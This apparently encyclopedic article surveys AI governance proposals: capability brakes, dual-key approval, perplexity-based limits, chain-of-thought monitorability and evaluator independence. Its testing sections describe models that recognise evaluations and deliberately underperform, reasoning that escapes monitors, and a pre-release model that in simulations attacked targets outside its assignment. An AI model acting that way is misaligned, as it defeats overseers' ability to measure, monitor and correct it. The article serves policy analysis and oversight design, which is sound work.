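# Capability brakes and dual-key approval for powerful AI models

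## What capability brakes and dual-key approval mean

A capability brake is a rule or mechanism that stops or slows the training or deployment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. Dual-key approval is a rule under which a decision takes effect only if two independent parties consent, for example the company that built the model and a public authority. A brake determines when to halt, and dual-key approval determines who decides, so a scheme can have one without the other. A company that halts its own training after an alarming test result is using a capability brake without dual-key approval. A rule that a company and a government must both agree to a release is dual-key approval, even if no test result triggers it.

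Both terms are descriptive labels for a family of proposals and practices, and no published proposal for AI models appears to use either as its name. The closest wording comes from Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a private capacity. He uses "capability restraint" for deliberate limits on the pace of AI development, and "building the brakes" for creating the option to slow down if stronger evidence shows a need. In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of four large AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* paraphrased their aim as a "verifiable brake on AI development". Other writers speak of pauses, kill switches or red lines, often meaning different mechanisms.

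### Models, weights and the stages of deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence when its developer makes it. During training, computers adjust the model's weights, a vast set of numbers that hold what the model has learned, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission, so control over a model depends largely on who holds its weights.

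Deployment usually widens in stages. The first is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write software or do research on its successor. A rule about public release does not cover this stage, and Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also apply to risky non-public uses.

A preview for chosen customers comes next. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a handful of critical-infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld the model from everyone else. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered. A preview limits access, but unauthorized users may still get in. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* cites reports that some did so within weeks.

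In a public service, anyone who signs up can send requests to the model through a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can still alter the model, refuse particular customers or switch the service off. In the last stage, the developer publishes the weights, and the model becomes an open-weight model that anyone can download. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* contrasts the leading American models, to which developers and increasingly the US government can cut off access, with the leading Chinese models, which users can host anywhere in the world.

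A US government report, NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, describes a mandatory version of this sequence, in which access widens as the developer evaluates the risks that appear after each step. Without such a mandate, a developer may go straight from internal use to publishing the weights. The order matters because only the last step is irreversible, so a brake on publication has to work before the weights are released. Just Security notes that nobody can withdraw the model after that.

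### What a brake acts on

Every brake needs a trigger, a measured condition that activates it. In most existing schemes, the trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which the developer must adopt stricter safeguards or stop. Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research itself. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under these policies, developers first respond to an approaching threshold by tightening security for the model's weights and adding protections against misuse. METR found that the policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if those measures prove insufficient, which means that a dangerous ability alone does not trigger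 a halt.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, treat thresholds more strictly, as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. They describe capability thresholds, "critical capability levels" and "red lines" as attempts to define a measurable point at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. They also object to companies deciding alone what is safe enough, since food and drug makers are not allowed to do so.

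A brake on training has different effects from a brake on deployment. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a halt to building more powerful models would leave today's chatbots running as before. Just Security proposes the reverse, in which a regulator could keep a dangerous model off the market but could not interfere while the developer trains, tests and refines it. This lets the developer experiment freely but does not cover internal deployment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a third design, a temporary government-mandated pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for itself.

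Using "brake" or "kill switch" loosely hides these differences. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains that lawmakers want kill switches though it is still unclear who would pull them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

### Release gates and stop orders

A release gate bars a developer from deploying a model until someone approves it. A stop order halts a model that was previously free to run. At a gate, the developer has to make the case for the model, and a slow review costs the developer money. With a stop order, the authority has to make the case against the model, and the public remains exposed to any risks from it until the authority acts.

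Both forms appeared in the United States in 2026. OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 from a limited preview to a broad launch after what the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls government approval in practice. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already in use.

Just Security prefers the gate, a power to pause a model before release, partly because of what happened to California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to build a kill switch into their models, and critics objected that a duty to shut models down after release would deter developers from publishing weights. The governor vetoed the bill. Pausing a model before release avoids this objection because nobody has to recall a model that others have already copied.

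But reviewers at a gate can judge a model only on what they know at the time. Some faults appear only when many people use the model, so a scheme also needs a stop order. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays reporting that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5, but that the government forced the model offline afterwards.

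### Automatic and discretionary triggers

A brake's trigger can be automatic, where a condition set in advance activates the brake, or discretionary, where someone decides at the time. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early automatic design, in which developers pause each time a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic announced one measure of each kind on 30 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. After training any model that advances the AI frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This wait is close to automatic because the rule requires it each time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also delayed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January. No rule required that delay, and Amodei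 stressed that no security incident had prompted it.

The two are less distinct than their labels suggest. Someone at Anthropic must still judge whether a given model "advances the frontier", and the company, which describes the waiting period as experimental, can presumably drop it. Automatic triggers nonetheless have a clear advantage, since people choose them before they know how much they will lose by obeying them. Rodriguez explains that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. The drawback is that a fixed trigger cannot respond to a danger its designers did not think to measure.

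Discretion is a further worry when a government controls the brake. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that officials may reasonably review frontier models before release, but distinguishes a governance process, with published thresholds and time limits, from a "reservation of discretion" that rests on relationships and too often on politics. With a governance process, a developer can work out beforehand what it must show instead of having to guess.

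### Two consents, two opposite effects

The effect of dual-key approval depends on which decision requires both consents. Suppose a company and a public agency each hold a key. The company wants its new model in use, and the agency considers the model dangerous. If release requires both consents, the agency can block it by withholding its own. But if the model is already in public use and both must consent to stop it, the company can keep it running despite the agency's objection.

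| Company wants the model in use | Agency wants the model in use | If release needs two consents | If stopping needs two consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Released | Keeps running |
| Yes | No | Not released | Keeps running |
| No | Yes | Not released | Keeps running |
| No | No | Not released | Stopped |

Under the first rule, the model goes into use only if both the company and the agency want it to. Under the second, it stays in use if either of them wants it to. Requiring two consents always favours whatever happens when nobody acts, which is waiting before release and continuing to run the model afterwards.

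A designer who wants the same caution at release and at shutdown therefore has to require both parties' consent to release a model but let either party stop it. Another option is to make continued operation depend on both, for example through a permit that lapses unless company and agency each renew it. Under either design, one party can shut down a useful service, whether or not it has a good reason. If release and shutdown both require two consents, an understaffed agency that never replies has the same effect as one that refuses, blocking a release but leaving a dangerous model running. A scheme therefore also needs a deadlock rule, which settles what happens when the keyholders disagree or one of them does not answer.

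OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview came close to dual-key approval. The company wanted to give customers access, and the government approved them "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo cited by The Decoder. The earlier Mythos preview had one key, because Anthropic decided by itself and no regulator could have overruled it. Whether a second approver prevents many mistakes depends on how independently it judges.

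### The nuclear origin and its limits

The idea of two keys comes from nuclear weapons, where it refers to two arrangements. One is the two-person rule. In an American Minuteman missile bunker, two officers each check the code in a launch order and then turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against one officer acting alone, whether by accident or malice. It does not limit the US president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent. Both officers serve in the same air force under the same commander.

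The other arrangement, a closer precedent for dual-key approval of AI, divided control between two governments. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States supplied Britain with Thor missiles, 60 of them at full strength, which British crews operated from 20 airfields. The agreement made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments" (FCDO, 1958). The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed wording for the agreement in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, and the final text of 22 February 1958 included all of it.

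The hardware matched the clause because the Royal Air Force's key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither side could do the other's part. The design also made launches faster. The warheads had to remain in American custody, and if they had all been stored at one base, readying the missiles would have taken up to 57 hours. With both keys on site, a launch took 15 minutes.

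Both governments had to consent to a launch. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the defence minister told the House of Commons that they could also revise the agreement at any time if both agreed, but that either could end it alone after five years.

Joint decision also required a procedure. *A matter of joint decision*, a historical study, traces the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how the British and American governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. The system still came under strain in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, because British and American personnel at the Thor sites were on different levels of alert.

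Writers disagree about how far nuclear control can guide AI policy. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, wants governments to control AI like nuclear technology now, and finds it absurd that private companies are allowed to build something their own executives compare to weaponizable nuclear material. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in that journal, argues against the comparison. It says that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and that states built the bomb and still guard it closely, whereas private companies build AI for profit and sell it into almost every part of the economy. It adds that the analogy gives nuclear governance too much credit, since its successes are still debated. These objections apply most strongly to copying the whole nuclear regime. Requiring two consents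 still makes sense for AI, but without two of the physical conditions that made it work for Thor missiles.

Dual-key approval for an AI model works only while the keyholders control every copy of its weights. A lock on a warhead controls its use because the warhead is a single object in one place. A model's weights are a file, and a copy runs as well as the original, so a thief or customer who has one can use the model without anyone's key.

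A missile launch happens at one moment, and the officers know when it has come. Publishing weights is similarly a single act that nobody can undo, but other kinds of deployment happen in stages. Access spreads from staff to chosen customers to the public, and the model's abilities can change along the way. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not require advances in the underlying model, and argue that rules centred on the model become less effective as more progress comes from such gains. A model that two keyholders approved in March may thus be part of a more dangerous system by September, even though nobody has trained a new one. An AI scheme has to specify which later changes, such as new tools or a wider group of customers, require a new decision from both keyholders.

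## Choosing what triggers a brake

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so a brake has to react to something measurable that tends to rise with the danger. Candidates include training compute, the size of the developer, measured abilities, expected harm and the loss of monitorability. These triggers differ in which dangerous models they miss and in how quickly technical progress makes them obsolete.

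### Training compute and the size of the developer

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can calculate it before training begins from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A compute threshold covers the largest training runs even when nobody knows which dangerous abilities to test for.

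A limit on training compute misses improvements that come from other sources. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI models, notes that OpenAI announced o1-preview shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The model worked through a problem at length before answering, so its ability depended partly on computing power it used after training. Every major laboratory has since adopted this method.

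Better training methods also weaken a fixed compute limit. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer just under the limit could train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. Lawmakers could lower the limit to compensate, but it would then also cover less efficient developers whose models pose no danger.

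Entity-based regulation attaches duties to the company instead of the model. Such a law covers a developer based on its revenue or its spending on AI research, and the duties can extend to everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). California's SB 53, which became law the same year, combines company and model criteria. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

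A large company cannot escape a purely entity-based rule by training a smaller model or by adding abilities after training. But the rule misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply and anyone who obtains a large company's weights. Both cases become more likely as the cost of training and running models falls. Size is also a poor guide to when a developer should stop, since passing $500 million in revenue does not make a company more dangerous. Size works better for deciding whom a law covers, which is also the purpose of the coverage thresholds in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

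### Measured capability and expected harm

A capability threshold measures danger more directly than a compute limit does. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for a harmful act, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and the brake applies if the model succeeds often enough. This catches small, efficient models that a compute limit would miss.

A brake triggered by capability tests misses abilities that nobody has tested. It also works late, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Capability tests can therefore hold back a release more easily than they can prevent a developer from creating a dangerous model. The scenario behind a threshold, such as a novice making a known pathogen with the model's help, stays relevant for years. The tests stop being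 useful much sooner, as models reach the top of the scale or test questions end up in training data.

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion in damage, that outcome adds $100 million a year to the expected harm. A trigger based on expected harm can account for circumstances that an ability test ignores. The same model is more dangerous with a million users than with ten, and less dangerous once software makers fix the flaws it can exploit. Anthropic's proposed bill also contains a harm threshold.

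Expected harm is hard to estimate because there are no records for calculating how often a disaster that has never happened will occur. If another analyst puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls from $100 million to $10 million, and no data can settle which figure is right. A company close to the limit has a reason to prefer the lower one. A limit on expected harm does not become obsolete as a compute limit does, because it is based on outcomes rather than a technique, but someone has to redo the estimate whenever the users, tools or defences change.

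### Loss of monitorability

Monitorability is how well overseers can follow what a model is doing and why. Much current monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A person or another model reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. Testers can measure monitorability by having models misbehave secretly in trial runs and calculating the share of cases the monitor catches. The brake would apply when that share falls below a set level.

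A trigger based on whether overseers understand a model's reasoning can respond to dangers its designers did not foresee. If a model invents a new kind of attack, existing ability tests may not cover it, but overseers can still tell that they no longer understand the model's reasoning. The trigger misses ordinary misuse, in which a model with readable reasoning helps a criminal. Measurements of how well overseers understand the model also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers thought to include.

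A trigger based on monitorability goes out of date differently from one based on compute because it depends on both the model and the tools for overseeing it. The brake applies earlier if models become harder to follow, and development can continue if monitoring improves. Developers still have to redesign the test when models reason in a new way, since reading the chain of thought is little use if a model doesn't write down its important reasoning.

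### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a combination of these ideas. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of a technical measure called perplexity and asked other developers to adopt the measure as a shared yardstick. In his essay of 22 November he proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example of such a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Once developers reached it, they would move to the next limit.

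Pachocki considers this urgent because AI may soon improve the methods for training AI. He thinks many fundamental advances could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. He expects AI to speed up work on monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep up with those advances.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may surpass human abilities. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their argument that even perfectly aligned AI, which does what its makers intend, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate that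 its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds, at which a developer would have to stop. It wants monitorability to be the main criterion for continuing past the first one, because it says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

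The proposal lacks the details it would need to work as a brake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Until developers agree on a number, no model can breach the limit. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a shared rule. It says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and a limit that bound every developer would keep it from being the only one at that disadvantage.

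### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, it learns to predict each next token in a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to hold conversations, reason and use tools. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a sample of text. For a sample of N tokens, it is

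perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

p(token) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, based on the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm, which gives 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 have a geometric mean of 1/8, so the perplexity is 8, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect score would be 1.

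OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, for which a perfect score is 0. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. The table gives the scores that Pachocki links to new abilities. The perplexities follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

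| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki values perplexity because he believes surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. It also has a practical advantage over ability tests because a developer can track it during pretraining and stop before the model is finished. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around, in a comment that thezvi reproduces.

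thezvi doubts that the scores explain as much as Pachocki suggests. Perplexity and mathematical ability have both improved over time, as has nearly everything else about these models, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. The scale also has no human reference point. A score of 0.76 gives no indication of whether a model is more or less capable than a mathematician, so a limit "relative to people" would need another measurement to connect the two.

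### Comparing scores between developers

Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose models A and B assign the same probability to a 1,000-byte piece of code, with a total loss of 200. Model A's tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens, and model B's splits it into 200. Their log-perplexities are 200/250 = 0.80 and 200/200 = 1.00. A brake triggered by log-perplexity below 0.90 would stop model A and allow model B, although they predict the code equally well.

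Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead removes this difference. In the example, both models have a loss of about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI head, suggested this unit when he published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model. He could compare that score directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test text. OpenAI's own figures may not be fully comparable with one another, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph does not correct for this.

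Even when scores are calculated per byte, they depend on the test text. Computer code follows strict rules and is repetitive, so it is usually easier to predict than a novel. A developer that trains mainly on code will do better on OpenAI's code sample than one that trains mainly on books, even if its model is less capable overall. A shared limit would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret.

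As a first step, thezvi would accept scores that let outsiders compare a developer's models with each other, but not with other developers' models. These scores would show how fast each developer is moving, but would not support a single limit for all developers.

### Why low perplexity is not the same as danger

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges, including that developers are difficult to compare and that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes the second objection from an engineer's point of view, arguing that a score for predicting text cannot show what a model will do when given access to other software. He would rather test whether models complete tasks, respect the limits of their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

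Pachocki also concedes that perplexity leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering the perplexity of its base model. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

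Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when perplexity is held constant. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other data. If it also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers facing such a limit would presumably also put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

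The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum. If so, evenly spaced limits on loss would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Developers could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover remark in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would score badly on ordinary text because the formula heavily penalises assigning almost no probability to the correct token. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 were altered to assign a probability of one in a million to one correct token in every hundred, its score would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's,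 while its reasoning could remain almost intact.

Larsen and his co-authors nonetheless think a temporary perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development. They consider it harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. Perplexity seems most useful as an early warning that a more capable base model is coming. A developer could then stop and test the model's abilities and monitorability before continuing.

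### How tests mislead

Tests can underestimate a model if testers do not draw out everything it can do, a failure known as weak elicitation. A model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions, additional tools or more attempts. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts at an attack, a single trial will miss the ability 95% of the time, while 100 trials have a more than 99% chance of revealing it. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has the same chance of succeeding at least once.

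Outside evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, show how much results depend on the set-up. The model scored far higher on one collection of interactive puzzles when evaluators used software with OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks than when they used a standard version. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version without its cyber safeguards and found that, in simulations, it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. This is evidence about the underlying model, but it doesn't show how often the public version would do the same. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* was already describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so the results also concerned an earlier version.

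A benchmark, or standardised test, becomes saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It can then no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Very hard tests have the opposite problem. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains that a model scoring zero seldom lacks the tested ability entirely. It may be close to solving many of the problems, so a small improvement could take it past a threshold without warning. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

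Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply. A brake that relied on such benchmarks might stop a model too early. But his evidence concerns research and office work, and attackers may need less reliability than employers do, because one success in many attempts can be enough.

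Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. She gives the example of a biology paper that claims a treatment suppresses production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model's ability to answer difficult questions about viruses doesn't show whether a novice could make a virus with its help, which would take a different experiment to test.

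Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to correct. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, or deliberately perform worse on a dangerous task. Giving it more attempts does not help if it holds back every time. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when developers are evaluating or training them, and expects current methods of checking their alignment to deteriorate further. Because the problem grows with capability, tests may become least reliable for the most capable models, which most need testing.

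### Error rates of a single test

Suppose developers build 20 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and a brake is triggered by a test that is right 90% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. On average, the brake stops 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 dangerous models and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 harmless ones. Half of the models it stops are harmless because harmless models are so much more common.

Now suppose the dangerous models often recognise the test and hide their abilities, so the test detects only half of them, while its results for the harmless models stay the same.

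| Average result for 20 models | Detects 90% of dangerous models | Detects 50% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Dangerous models released | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmless models stopped | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmless models released | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The number of dangerous models that reach the public rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0. But developers and regulators would see only a small drop in the average number of models stopped, from 3.6 to 2.8, and could not easily tell whether the test had stopped working or developers had built safer models that year.

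A stricter test would catch more dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones. A second independent check can change both error rates, depending on how the scheme combines the two results.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Many results will be neither a clear pass nor a clear failure, so the scheme needs a rule for them. Suppose the results are unclear for 6 of the 20 models, and 1 of those 6 is dangerous. If the developer must prove that a model is safe, all 6 have to wait, including the 5 harmless ones. If the authority must prove that a model is dangerous, all 6 go into use, including the dangerous one.

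The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a model with an unclear result is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and D the harm from delaying a harmless one. Waiting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D. In the example p is 1/6, so waiting is better if H is more than five times D. H is plainly far more than five times D for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but it may not be for one that might write somewhat more convincing spam.

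Incentives are another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best and can pay for more tests. A developer gains from weak tests if unclear results lead to release, but has a reason to produce better evidence if they lead to delay. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing a threshold.

The objection is that nobody can prove a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers who find nothing may not have tried hard enough, so an authority that demanded certainty could block every model indefinitely. It is more realistic for a developer to show that its safeguards would work even if the model had the ability, for example by paying outsiders to try to defeat them.

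The standard can also vary with how serious a mistake would be. A limited preview, which the developer can withdraw, might go ahead on evidence far too weak to justify publishing the weights. The authority should set these standards before testing begins, including how hard testers must try and how long an unclear result can delay the model. Otherwise, each side can interpret the same result to support the decision it wants.

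## Choosing who holds each key

A keyholder has to understand the model, be willing to refuse approval, have the legal power to enforce a refusal, and decide in time for the decision to matter. No candidate meets all four requirements well. Executives know the most about a model but also gain the most from releasing it. A judge gains nothing from the release but has to rely on others for the facts. Foreign governments could also hold keys, as Britain did for American Thor missiles, but the candidates in the main American proposals of 2026 are all domestic.

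### Executives and the board

A developer's executives see its test results first and can order more tests. They can also stop a model within hours, because they don't need permission to withdraw their own product. OpenAI used that freedom when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. But a company that refuses to release a model loses revenue and may lose customers.

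Executives wrote many of the limits on their own decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy for deciding whether to develop and deploy models. The company revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Outsiders cannot rely on a limit that the company can change whenever it likes, even if the frequent revisions simply mean that Anthropic is learning.

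Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the government set minimum standards for such policies. The regulator would update them regularly but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. Each developer would also name an officer responsible for its policy, which would make it harder for executives to blame one another for a bad release.

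A company's board of directors can overrule or dismiss its executives. But directors usually meet only a few times a year, and they learn about a model mainly from the executives they supervise. They may also lack the support to enforce a decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

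A safety committee of the board, which the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for, can give a single release more attention. It works better as a second keyholder if evaluators report to it directly and its members own no shares in the company. But the committee still belongs to a company that loses business when a release is delayed, so giving one key to the executives and the other to the board provides only weak independence.

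### Independent and embedded evaluators

An independent evaluator can learn nearly as much about a model as its developer knows if the developer must cooperate. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed this requirement in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, unredacted copies of its risk reports and reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. They could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, but they could publish other concerns, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

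Evaluators have no legal power to stop a model, so they hold a key only if a law makes their approval a condition of release. Under most of the American proposals, they give expert evidence and someone else decides.

Developers would usually pay their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that evaluators could become rubber stamps. Anthropic's framework describes a related problem, "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Much of the pressure would remain under this rule, because a developer could still choose a more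 lenient evaluator for its next contract.

ARI would route all fees through a fund the regulator administers and cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from any one developer. An evaluator that earns 80% of its income from one developer might not survive losing that client, but it could survive losing one that provides 20%. The small number of developers limits how low the cap can go. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so an evaluator with no other clients could not meet a cap below 20%.

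Another remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. ARI would start with government examiners alone, because it thinks no healthy market of private evaluators exists yet. Once enough private evaluators qualified, the government and one evaluator chosen by the developer would each do an assessment. Later, a second private evaluator, assigned by the government, could replace the government examiners in most cases. A marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review, which could expose a lenient evaluator.

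The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would license evaluators, who must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The evaluator could keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Evaluators would therefore protect themselves by reporting problems, which would offset some of the pressure to please a client. The rule may also encourage them to list every minor concern.

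The same bill would have evaluators weigh a model's benefits as well as its dangers. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. If the chance were 3%, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Much of the evidence about benefits will come from the developer, and an evaluator that specialises in dangerous abilities may be unable to check it.

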